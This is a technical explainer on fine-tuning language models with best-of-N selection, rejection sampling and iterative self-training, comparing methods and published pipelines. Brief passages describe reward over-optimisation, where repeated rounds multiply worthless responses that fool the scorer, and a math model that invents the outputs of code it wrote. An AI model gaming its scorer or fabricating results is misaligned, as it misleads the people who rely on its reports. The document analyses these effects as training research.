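SFT does not use the rejected responses, so raising the probability of an accepted one takes probability from the alternatives in general, not specifically from those the scorer ranked low.

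### How closely SFT matches best-of-N

Amini and colleagues tested SFT on a small GPT-2 model that continued film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. They trained with 16 values of N from 10 to 600, using two random seeds for each. SFT moved the model further from the reference policy than the other training methods did and gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They show this in a plot, without giving numbers for individual runs.

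Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the original model of at most 1.4 nats at N = 10 and 5.4 nats at N = 600. If the trained model diverges by more than this, the excess comes from the training rather than the intended effect of selection.

Gui and colleagues also used SFT to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on best-of-8 responses, for dialogue and for summarising Reddit posts. The trained model improved only marginally on the reference model, whereas a perfect copy of best-of-8 would have had a win rate of 88.9% against it. They call SFT "data inefficient". Both papers found that SFT gained little reward for how much it changed the model, though Gui and colleagues emphasise the small gain and the other paper emphasises the large change.

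These experiments used small models and rewards that don't measure whether an answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues found that SFT did much better on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. So the evidence doesn't show that SFT generally fails, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained on best-of-64 responses performs like best-of-64 sampling.

### Training with the divergence reversed

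Variational best-of-N, the method that Amini and colleagues propose, minimises KL(π_θ ‖ π_sel). With continuous rewards, this means maximising the KL-regularised objective derived earlier for best-of-N:

(N − 1) · E_{y∼π_θ}[ log F(y) ] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The model being trained generates the responses, and each one gets a reward based on its rank among the reference policy's responses. A bad response therefore lowers the objective directly, whereas SFT never trains the model on its own mistakes. The drawback is that the method needs reinforcement learning, in this case PPO.

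The method also needs an estimate of F, the probability that a response from the reference policy scores below a given response. Before training, Amini and colleagues sampled M responses to each prompt from the reference policy. They then estimated F for a new response by counting how many of the M scored below it. For 1.14% of prompts, a statistical test could distinguish the reward distribution estimated with M = 100 from one estimated with 600 samples. With M = 250, it could not distinguish them for any prompt. Even M = 32, which took ten minutes to compute on one GPU, gave competitive results.

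N appears in the objective only as a multiplier, so aiming for best-of-512 requires no more samples than aiming for best-of-4. A response that scores below all M samples needs special treatment, because its estimated F is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The summarisation experiment used a smooth curve fitted to the estimates.

The methods were compared on film reviews by which of their results lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other result did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. One of the competing methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

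| Method | Share of front, win rate against KL | Share of front, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the original reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

The paper reports the same shares for the plots that include SFT, so SFT's share is zero. Best-of-N still did better than any of the trained models.

On summarisation, with N = 100 and a larger reward model as the judge, variational best-of-N beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. Amini and colleagues trained only on posts about relationships, but most methods did about as well on other topics. This suggests that what a model learns from selected responses can transfer to somewhat different prompts.

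BOND, the method from Sessa and colleagues, combines both directions. As Dai and Du write it, the objective to minimise is

(1 − α) · KL(π_sel ‖ π_θ) + α · KL(π_θ ‖ π_sel),

where α lies between 0 and 1. The first term is SFT on best-of-N responses, and the second is the variational objective. Increasing α puts more weight on avoiding bad responses and less on covering all the good ones. If the model is flexible enough, both terms have the same minimum, so α matters only because real models and datasets are limited. BOND can also approach a large N by repeatedly imitating best-of-2, which Amini and colleagues describe as saving training time at the cost of a cruder estimate of log F.

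### Using the worst response as well

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, keeps a fixed dataset but adds the lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Let y_b be the best of the N responses and y_w the worst. The loss is

α · [ −log π_θ(y_b|x) ] + (1 − α) · [ D(y_b, y_w) − c_N ]²,

where D is the change in the log of the two responses' probability ratio:

D(y_b, y_w) = log[ π_θ(y_b|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ] − log[ π_ref(y_b|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ].

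The target c_N is the average change that best-of-N itself would make. Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N·F^(N−1), so the change is (N − 1)·(log F(y_b) − log F(y_w)). On average, log F is −1/N for the best of N responses and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst, which gives

c_N = (N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

This value is 1 for N = 2, 5.5 for N = 4 and 18.15 for N = 8. A developer doesn't have to tune it.

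Used alone, the squared term constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A model can satisfy it by making both responses less likely, provided that the worst one loses more. The lost probability shifts to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that these tended to be very long. The SFT term prevents this by keeping the best response likely. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005 so that the two terms contributed about equally.

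Gui and colleagues present best-of-N as the minimum of both terms, but it only approximately minimizes the squared term. Best-of-N produces a change of c_N on average, but the change varies between pairs, so a slightly weaker policy can have a smaller squared error. Among policies proportional to π_ref·F^s, the squared term is lowest at s = 0.5 for N = 2, where best-of-2 has s = 1, and at about s = 5.7 for N = 8, where best-of-8 has s = 7. Minimizing the squared term for N = 8 therefore gives a policy closer to best-of-7, which is a small error in practice.

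With N = 8, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85% on dialogue, close to the 88.9% for best-of-8. Other methods with similar win rates changed the responses much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The same reward model selected the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well the trained model learned to produce responses that score highly under that reward model, not whether people liked them.

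BoNBoN did much worse in the comparison by Amini and colleagues, where it made up only 4% to 7% of the Pareto front. Each paper's own method came out ahead. BoNBoN had only two responses for each of 5,000 prompts in the film-review experiment, while Gui and colleagues used over 100,000 dialogues, so the amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Neither paper shows which method a developer should prefer with a large model.

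### Training a model that will still use best-of-N

The methods above are meant to make best-of-N unnecessary when the model is used. Inference-aware fine-tuning, developed by Chow and colleagues and described by Dai and Du, is meant for developers who will keep drawing N responses and returning the best. It therefore applies the training loss to the best-of-N policy of the model being trained.

Suppose that, in the two-output case, the developer wants the better output 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. Ordinary SFT trains the model to produce them at those rates, but applying best-of-2 then raises the better output's share to 94%. Inference-aware SFT instead trains the model to produce each output half the time, so that best-of-2 returns the better one 75% of the time.

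The more important difference concerns variety. Suppose algebra solves 60% of a set of problems, trial and error solves the other 40%, and the model can't predict which method a problem needs. If the model gives one answer, its best policy is to always use algebra, which succeeds 60% of the time. With four answers and a verifier, that policy still succeeds only 60% of the time. Using algebra for 53% of answers and trial and error for the rest raises the best-of-4 success rate to 94% but lowers the single-answer rate to 51%.

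The same objective gives more weight to hard prompts. A 0.01 rise in a prompt's pass rate increases its best-of-4 success rate by about 0.029 if the pass rate is 0.1, 0.005 if it is 0.5, and 0.00004 if it is 0.9.

Selecting the highest-scoring response is not a smooth operation, so training can't differentiate through it directly. Chow and colleagues replace the best-of-N policy with an approximation proportional to

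π_θ(y|x) · exp( β_N · w_θ(x, y) ).

Here w_θ is the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh response from the current model, and β_N grows with N. In the supervised version, the gradient raises the probability and the win rate of expert responses. It also lowers the probability of responses that best-of-N already selects, so the model stops making them more likely when selection will find them anyway.

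In the reinforcement learning version, the reward used for training can differ from the score used for selection, which helps when the scorer is imperfect. If best-of-N selects a bad response because the scorer rated it too highly, the training reward can still be low, and the model learns to generate it less often. Dai and Du give the objectives but no measurements. Their derivation shows that a model trained for best-of-N can be worse at giving a single answer, so the developer needs to know how many responses the deployed system will generate.

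### Does filtering make a difference?

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) directly compares SFT with and without a filter on agents that write software. GLM-4.6 attempted tasks based on real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. The same model then judged each result against the human developers' change. It could return comments for up to three rounds of revision, and the pipeline discarded work that still scored below 0.8. The paper lists 1,181 tasks for both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

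| Test | Before SFT | SFT, unfiltered | SFT, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

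Filtering clearly prevented a severe drop in performance, but the evidence that it improved the original model is weak. The average rose only because of SciCode, and without that test it fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485. The SciCode scores are consistent with a test of 65 problems, of which the model would have solved 4 before training and 11 after.

Wrong answers alone can't explain the collapse without filtering. If the selection rule accepts everything, π_sel equals π_ref, and SFT on a model's own samples should on average leave the model unchanged. The paper attributes the drop to noise in the self-generated data, which made the model "unlearn" its abilities. But the sampling settings may have differed from those in training, or the agents may have run in different software from that used in the tests, as they did for SWE-bench. A filter may remove many of the samples affected by such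 problems, so its benefit here may be partly due to excluding broken runs.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Each model first learned from a stronger teacher's reasoning. It then attempted each of 40,000 training reactions eight times and trained on attempts that reached the recorded product. After that, it trained with DPO on its own correct and incorrect attempts.

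| Stage | 8-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| SFT on its own correct attempts | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

For the smaller model, the filtered step added 7.9 points on 5,000 test reactions, far more than sampling error in the test would explain. Skipping the filtered step and going straight from the teacher's reasoning to DPO gained only about half of the 11.8 points that the filtered step and DPO added together, which would put the accuracy at roughly 37%. But skipping the step also removes a round of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. For the larger model, skipping it made no measurable difference. Aneesh and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

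The models' results on the training reactions help explain the difference between them. After learning from the teacher, the smaller model was correct in 16.6% of its attempts and the larger one in 85.8%. If every reaction had the average pass rate p, training on correct attempts could lower the loss by log(1/p), which is 1.80 for the smaller model and only 0.15 for the larger. Aneesh and colleagues recommend measuring the failure rate before deciding whether to run this training step. Measuring it takes little extra work because the developer has to sample the attempts anyway.

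### Comparison with reinforcement learning

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. For SFT, a stronger teacher model wrote one response to each question. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
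|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

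Reinforcement learning did better than plain SFT on good responses for seven of the eight models, and using both did best wherever the researchers tried it. Reinforcement learning had one advantage in this comparison, because it generates many responses to each question and learns from the wrong ones too. The comparison also didn't use best-of-N selection, so it shows the limits of plain SFT on good responses but not what a larger N could add.

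SFT improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in up to 128 attempts more than reinforcement learning did. This fits the theory, because SFT spreads probability over everything in the data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it. For a developer who plans to follow SFT with reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, SFT may therefore be more useful than its single-answer accuracy suggests.

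### Sampling temperature and starting checkpoint

SFT teaches the model to reproduce the sampled distribution at temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the samples. Suppose a model produces two outputs with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06. After SFT on samples drawn at 0.5, even without selection, the model produces the outputs with probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 1. If the developer serves the trained model at 0.5, the probabilities become 0.996 and 0.004.

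Low-temperature sampling can therefore reduce variety in a way that looks like an effect of selection. To separate the two effects, the developer can train a control model on randomly chosen candidates from the same pool. The developer also needs to test the trained model at the temperature it will run at. In the summarisation experiment by Amini and colleagues, BoNBoN and DPO were competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but did much worse at 0.75 and 1, where their average rewards were close to or below the untrained model's.

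The starting checkpoint doesn't affect the ideal minimum, but it affects how much the model must learn from the data. The model that generated the candidates is already within 0.64 of the best-of-4 policy. Yuan and colleagues instead started from an earlier pretrained model, which must also learn the format and the task from the selected data. That choice makes sense with a large dataset that includes the original training examples, especially if the earlier fine-tuning had overfitted. With a few thousand selected responses, continuing from the current model seems safer.

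The current model must also be good enough to produce responses worth selecting. Aneesh and colleagues could not have started with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which was right 1.2% of the time. When given few-shot prompts with worked examples, it repeated the starting material in more than half of its valid answers. The teacher's reasoning raised the pass rate enough for the model to learn from its own attempts.

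### The model's own samples or another model's

Training a model on its own samples mostly makes it more reliable at things it can already do. In the chemistry study's tests with repeated sampling, the smaller model's accuracy with one answer rose by about 13 points over the two self-training stages, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points. In most classes of reaction, the most common of nine answers from the earlier model already did as well as one answer from the final model.

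Training on another model's responses can teach a model something new, and it can also remove habits that the model's own correct answers would reinforce. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the exception in the comparison by Javaheri and colleagues, often wrote Python code and then invented the code's output. Many of its correct answers came from this habit, so reinforcement learning strengthened it. The teacher's responses contained no such code, and SFT on them eliminated the habit. Selecting the model's own correct answers for training would probably have kept it, because the verifier checks only the final answer.

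Responses from a stronger model don't always help more than a model's own. *daVinci-Agency* trained GLM-4.6 on 66,000 agent runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowered its average score on six tests from 0.441 to 0.373. Training it instead on 239 of its own selected runs raised the average to 0.475. The same 239 runs improved three Qwen models by only 0.004 to 0.012. The datasets contain different tasks and the models differ in ability, so these results don't isolate the effect of which model wrote the responses.

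Gui and colleagues made a somewhat cleaner comparison. Preference training on the best and worst of the model's own eight responses substantially outperformed the same training on the responses originally supplied with the datasets, even though the model was weak. A developer who wants to improve a particular behaviour without changing much else has good reason to try the model's own samples first, but they are of little use for a task that the model almost never solves.

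### Forgetting earlier abilities

SFT doesn't directly constrain the model's behavior on prompts outside the training set, so a small divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its other abilities. In the filtered run of *daVinci-Agency*, scores on software tasks rose slightly, while the customer-service score fell from 0.675 to 0.632.

Training on another version of the dataset, with 2,786 runs on isolated pull requests, hurt the model far more. After SFT, its SWE-bench score fell from 0.608 to 0.166 and its average over six tests from 0.441 to 0.315. The paper attributes the drop to the lack of connected, multi-stage tasks. But this version was also almost 12 times as large as the successful 239-run version, so the model had many more updates in which to drift. Testing checkpoints from several points in training would help distinguish these explanations.

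A model can also lose reasoning habits that the usual tests don't measure. Before training, the smaller chemistry model reconsidered its reasoning in every response, as measured by phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". The teacher did this in 11% of its responses. After SFT on the teacher's responses, the smaller model did it in 13%, and training on its own correct attempts hardly changed this rate. Asking the model to consider alternatives brought some of the phrases back but did not improve accuracy.

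A developer can reduce forgetting by using fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate or mixing in earlier training examples. If those examples aren't available, the developer can sample replacements from the reference policy on a broad set of unrelated prompts and add them to the dataset without selecting among them. By the same formula as for the selected data, their loss equals KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant, so training on them pulls the model back towards its original behaviour on those prompts. The sampling temperature must be 1, since any other setting would teach the model a different distribution.

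## Where pipelines place the step, and what repeating it does

Developers usually run selection and SFT partway through training, more than once, or both. Lambert notes that the step can follow instruction tuning, preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with a verifier. Its position determines the reference policy, and therefore which responses are available to select. Many pipelines repeat the step, using the newly trained model to generate the next batch of candidates.

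### Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, V1 to V5. Meta trained better reward models as new batches of human comparisons arrived. In each round, the most recent chat model generated K answers per prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the top-scoring answers. Until V4, Meta used only this method to optimise the model against the reward. After that, it also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

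Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates. Meta trained the smaller models on the answers selected from those candidates, so for them the step was also distillation from a stronger model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) kept the same basic step, with K usually between 10 and 30. The candidates came from the latest chat model or the checkpoint that was best at a particular ability. Preference training with DPO followed SFT. Meta left out rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no gains on its benchmarks. Human annotators instead compared or edited individual messages within a dialogue.

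### Collecting the output of reinforcement learning

The Llama 2 pipeline used selection to prepare a model for PPO. Pipelines for reasoning models often reverse the order and put reinforcement learning before selection. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek first trained expert models for domains such as mathematics and code, using SFT and reinforcement learning. It then used rejection sampling on the experts' output to build SFT data for the final model. DeepSeek wanted to keep the accuracy of long reasoning while making the responses more concise.

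*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) placed the step between two stages of reinforcement learning. The checkpoint from the first stage generated several responses to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers, translation and similar tasks, fine-tuned the base model on the combined set, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

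A model can reach a correct final answer by a bad route, especially when it can search for the answer. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) kept only search-agent runs that ended in a correct answer, then used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check them for shortcuts. The paper started with SFT because correct runs were too rare for reinforcement learning to work efficiently from scratch.

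*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model that interprets images and plans robot actions, describes a pipeline that filters more heavily. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model draws four reasoning attempts per question. An attempt must reach a reward threshold that depends on the type of task, and a language model then checks whether the reasoning is coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the image. The pipeline also favours questions on which the attempts agree.

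This produced about a million examples. The developers used them, together with ordinary question-and-answer data, to train a new model from the earlier pretrained checkpoint. They then trained two specialist models by reinforcement learning, one on tasks with continuous rewards and the other on tasks with discrete rewards, and merged their weights.

The report calls the sampling "best-of-N", but the rule applies a set of filters and doesn't pick the highest-scoring response. The preference for agreement could shift the data strongly towards easy questions. If all four attempts had to be correct, questions with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would survive 66%, 6% and 0.01% of the time, respectively. The report doesn't say how the preference works, so it may be much weaker than this.

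The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 tests, compared with 61.2 for the strongest competitor of similar size. That comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show what selection contributed. *EmbodiedMind*, the other robot-planning model from 2026, also applies reinforcement learning after filtered SFT, using the prompts that the base model never solved.

### Filtering against a safety specification

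OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies filtered SFT to safety, starting with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each prompt, the developers put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and a response. A reward model that is also given the rules scores the result, and the developers filter the data by score. They then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the filtered data, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules when they are not in the prompt. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

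Here the model is given the rules when it generates responses but not when it is used. Selection still makes a response at most N times as likely, but that limit is relative to the model with the rules. If the model cites the right rule in 60% of its responses with the rules and 1% without them, SFT would train it toward a sixtyfold increase even if the filter rejected nothing. When the same reward model is used for both filtering and reinforcement learning, a bad response that passes the filter can earn a high reward again in reinforcement learning.

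OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and made fewer unnecessary refusals. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the filter caused the improvement.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a version in which a stronger reasoning model writes the training responses for a weaker one. Larger teachers gave harmful responses to fewer of the training prompts, so the filter has more to remove when the teacher is small.

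| Pipeline | Draws per prompt | What the rule keeps | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | K | The response with the highest reward | The value of K, tie rule |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Usually 10 to 30 | The response with the highest reward | Tie rule |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | "Multiple" | Correct responses | Number of draws, any limit per prompt |
| OpenAI, deliberative alignment | Not stated | Responses that pass a reward-model filter | Number of draws, threshold, tie rule |
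| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | 4 | Responses that pass the filters | Thresholds, any limit per prompt |

The Llama reports don't state tie rules, but this probably matters little, since reward models with continuous scores seldom give two different responses the same score. The missing limits on how many responses were kept per prompt matter more. If DeepSeek kept every correct response, most of its data came from easy prompts, and if it capped the number per prompt, it needed a tie rule to choose among the correct ones.

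### What exact repetition would do

Suppose SFT reproduced the selection policy perfectly and the scorer never changed. After one round of best-of-N, the model would produce a response scoring no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, because all N of the original draws would have to score no higher. A second round raises this probability to the power N again, which gives F(y)^(N²). The same is true of F⁻(y), so after k rounds the policy is

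π_k(y) = F(y)^(N^k) − F⁻(y)^(N^k).

This is the formula for a single round of best-of-N^k. The equivalence also holds for tied rewards if the rule chooses at random among the tied draws, because that leaves their relative probabilities unchanged in every round.

For the model with three possible responses, of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, repeated best-of-4 gives:

| Rounds | Total draws per prompt | Equivalent single round | Worst | Middle | Best |
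|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Best-of-4 | 0.0081 | 0.6480 | 0.3439 |
| 2 | 8 | Best-of-16 | below 0.0001 | 0.1853 | 0.8147 |
| 3 | 12 | Best-of-64 | below 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.9988 |

Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 draws per prompt, whereas a single round of best-of-64 needs 64. After two rounds of training, each draw already has the quality of the best of 16 original draws, so comparing four of them is like comparing 64 original draws. Six rounds of best-of-2 would also take 12 draws, and two rounds of best-of-8 would take 16. The choice between these depends more on the compute each training run takes and the error it adds than on the number of draws.

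Sessa and colleagues use this result to avoid choosing a large N in advance. In iterative BOND, the model learns to imitate best-of-n sampling from an "anchor" model, with n as small as 2, and the current model periodically becomes the new anchor. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a variant that moves the anchor gradually, by an exponential moving average. A small n requires fewer draws and makes the target less sensitive to errors in estimating F, since the target depends on F^(n−1).

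Repeating the step exactly keeps raising the average reward toward that of the highest-reward response the original model could give. The gains shrink with each round because selection itself narrows the distribution of rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, three rounds of best-of-4 add 1.03, 0.74 and 0.58 standard deviations of the original rewards, and the first round alone reduces the standard deviation by 30%.

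For continuous rewards, each exact round of best-of-4 produces a model with a KL divergence of 0.64 from the model that started the round. After three rounds, these divergences add up to 1.91, but the final model's divergence from the original is 3.17. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will therefore underestimate the total change.

### Repetition with a verifier

With a verifier, the result is different if the pipeline breaks ties at random and drops prompts on which every response fails. On every prompt that yields a response, an exact first round leaves only the passing responses, in their original proportions. Every draw in later rounds then passes, so choosing one at random leaves the policy unchanged on these prompts.

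Later rounds can still produce correct responses to prompts that had none before. At a pass rate of 0.1, four draws include at least one correct response 34% of the time. If the pass rate stays at 0.1 until a draw succeeds, the chance of success by the end of the third round is 72%. Training on other prompts may raise the pass rate. So if a second round with a verifier improves accuracy, either the first round fitted its data imperfectly or the model has learned something that helps with new prompts.

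Both assumptions about the rule matter. If the code has to accept a response even when all of them fail, best-of-N^k applies again, and three exact rounds of best-of-4 raise a pass rate from 10% to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%. If the tie rule keeps the shortest passing response, responses get shorter with each round. On a prompt that the model always answers correctly, the response is on average shorter than 80% of the original responses after one round of best-of-4 and shorter than 98% of them after three, so a rule that removes only padding in the first round may remove reasoning by the third.

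### A documented loop

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for a loop like RAFT's. Each iteration uses 32 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and trains the current model on the 2,048 highest-scoring responses.

They ran ten iterations on OpenLLaMA-3B, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Over the full run, the model generated 655,360 responses and trained on 20,480 of them. They found this far more sample-efficient than drawing every batch from the starting checkpoint, as the N^k result would suggest.

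Ten exact rounds of best-of-32 would equal best-of-32^10, or about 10^15 draws, with a KL divergence of up to 34. A real loop falls far short of this. Each batch uses a new sample of prompts, so one round helps the next only if the model generalises. When collecting data for some of their other experiments, Lin and colleagues ran the loop until the reward was fairly stable.

### Why real rounds fall short or go astray

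Small shortfalls in fitting compound over repeated rounds. As Beirami and colleagues remark, the best-of-N formula also makes sense when N is not a whole number, so we can describe an imperfect round by the value m that it achieves. After k rounds, the model reaches best-of-m^k. If SFT on best-of-4 data moves the model only as far as exact best-of-2 would, three rounds give best-of-8, with a win rate of 89% instead of 98%. With m = 1.3, they give best-of-2.2 and a win rate of 69%. Given how little SFT on best-of-8 data gained in the experiments by Gui and colleagues, the lower figures are plausible.

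The model can also lose variety by chance, independently of the score. Suppose there are two equally good ways to write one kind of response, and each round's training set contains M examples of that kind. Chance makes one way slightly more common in the sample, the model learns the new proportions, and the next sample is drawn from them. On average, the probability that two new responses differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round. Ten rounds remove only 0.5% of the variety with 2,048 examples per round, but 65% with ten examples per round. Variety can therefore look stable on common prompts while rare kinds of response become uniform.

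Sampling at a temperature below 1 adds to this, because each round of SFT sharpens the distribution again. At a temperature of 0.7, a phrasing that the model uses 80% of the time rises to 98% after three rounds, even without selection. *Llama 2* reports that the best temperature changed during training. With 10 to 100 responses drawn from a model that had been through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest rewards, and the developers concluded that the temperature needs readjusting between rounds.

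Loss of variety also weakens selection. *Llama 2* treats the gap between the highest and the median reward in a set of responses as the potential gain from training on the best. If all the responses are nearly the same, the gap shrinks, whatever N is. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers construct preference data, describes this concentration on a few favoured responses as a common result of alignment training. Some of the remedies it lists change how the model generates candidates, for example by asking it for several plausible answers along with their probabilities. Others change the selection, for example by adding a filter that protects good but rare responses.

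Errors in the score also compound over rounds. In the earlier example, where one response in 100 is worthless but gets a high score, three exact rounds of best-of-4 do not look safe, though a single round did.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Average true value | Responses that fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 92% |

The average true value still rises in the second round, while the share of worthless responses almost quadruples. A developer who keeps N small to limit over-optimisation also has to limit the number of rounds or change the scorer.

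### New reward models

Replacing the scorer between rounds can remove errors that a fixed scorer would amplify. Suppose each of two scorers wrongly gives top scores to a different 1% of responses, all of them worthless. Two exact rounds of best-of-4 with the first scorer leave 15% of the responses worthless and an average true value of 0.80. Using the second scorer for the second round instead cuts the worthless share to below 0.001% and raises the average to 0.94. This works because the first round removes nearly all the responses that the second scorer would overrate, and the second scorer ranks the first scorer's mistakes last.

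This example is the best case, because each scorer correctly scores every response that the other overrates. Two reward models trained on similar comparisons will share some of their errors, and repeating the step amplifies the shared errors. New comparisons help most when they include responses from the current model, since those are the responses the next scorer has to score.

*Llama 2* offers encouraging but indirect evidence. Its developers compared their reward models with a more general one trained on open datasets and saw no sign that the two were diverging. They suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this, but they didn't test a version with a fixed reward model. Successive versions of the chat model improved relative to ChatGPT according to both the developers' reward models and GPT-4, though the advantage was smaller under GPT-4. Some gap is to be expected because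 the developers' reward models had also been used to select responses for training.

### Keeping earlier samples and earlier weights

Up to V3, each Llama 2 model trained only on samples from the round before. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added top-performing samples from all the earlier rounds. It reports, without giving figures, that this brought considerable improvements and dealt with these regressions.

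The report doesn't say whether the earlier samples were ranked against the new ones, which affects how much variety they could restore. Suppose four candidates per prompt from each of three exact rounds go into one pool. The best response in the pool is equivalent to best-of-84 (4 + 16 + 64), and it comes from the last round 76% of the time, so selecting from the pool would discard most of the old samples. Adding each round's winners to the dataset without comparing them again would keep more of the old behaviour but lower the average reward.

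Lin and colleagues measured forgetting directly. As the reward rose over the iterations, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training a small set of added weights, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. Each method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward.

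A simpler method, averaging the weights of the models from before and after the loop, gave the best trade-off. Another method mixed pretraining data into training, in amounts up to four times the size of the alignment data. It did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. Even the largest amount of added data was a tiny fraction of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so many abilities may have been missing from it. These results come from one small model and its pretraining data, and old responses to the prompts a developer cares about may work better than a small sample of all the pretraining data.

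Another option is to keep the data from a round and discard its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* both return to an earlier checkpoint for SFT. The second report explains that continuing from the model trained by reinforcement learning would carry over its narrow range of responses. Restarting removes damage that exists only in the weights, but any narrowness in the samples still passes to the new model. Both pipelines had at least hundreds of thousands of examples, which makes restarting practical. The *Hy-Embodied* developers ran the cycle once and found that sufficient.

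Adding new prompts guards against a different failure. When a prompt returns in every round, the model can memorise its selected response, and then all N candidates are nearly identical. Meta added new prompts as training went on, and so did Lin and colleagues. With a verifier, new prompts are also useful because the model learns nothing more from a prompt it always solves.

### Selection and SFT as a policy gradient

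Reinforcement learning repeats the same cycle of sampling, scoring and updating on a much shorter timescale. In the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, the model generates a response y and each update moves its weights in the direction

(r(y) − b) · ∇log π_θ(y),

where ∇log π_θ(y) is the direction that makes y more probable and b is a baseline, usually an average reward. SFT on selected samples moves the weights along w(y)·∇log π_θ(y), where w is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The first step of SFT on a model's own samples is therefore a policy-gradient step that uses acceptance as the reward and has no baseline.

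GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, takes the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline. In its standard form, it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four answers to the train question, the weights are:

| Response | Reward | SFT on best-of-4 | GRPO, reward model | SFT on passing responses | GRPO, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
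| Worked answer, correct | 2.3 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare answer, correct | 1.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| "2 hours 55 minutes" | 0.4 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1 |
| "3 hours 15 minutes" | −0.6 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 | −1 |

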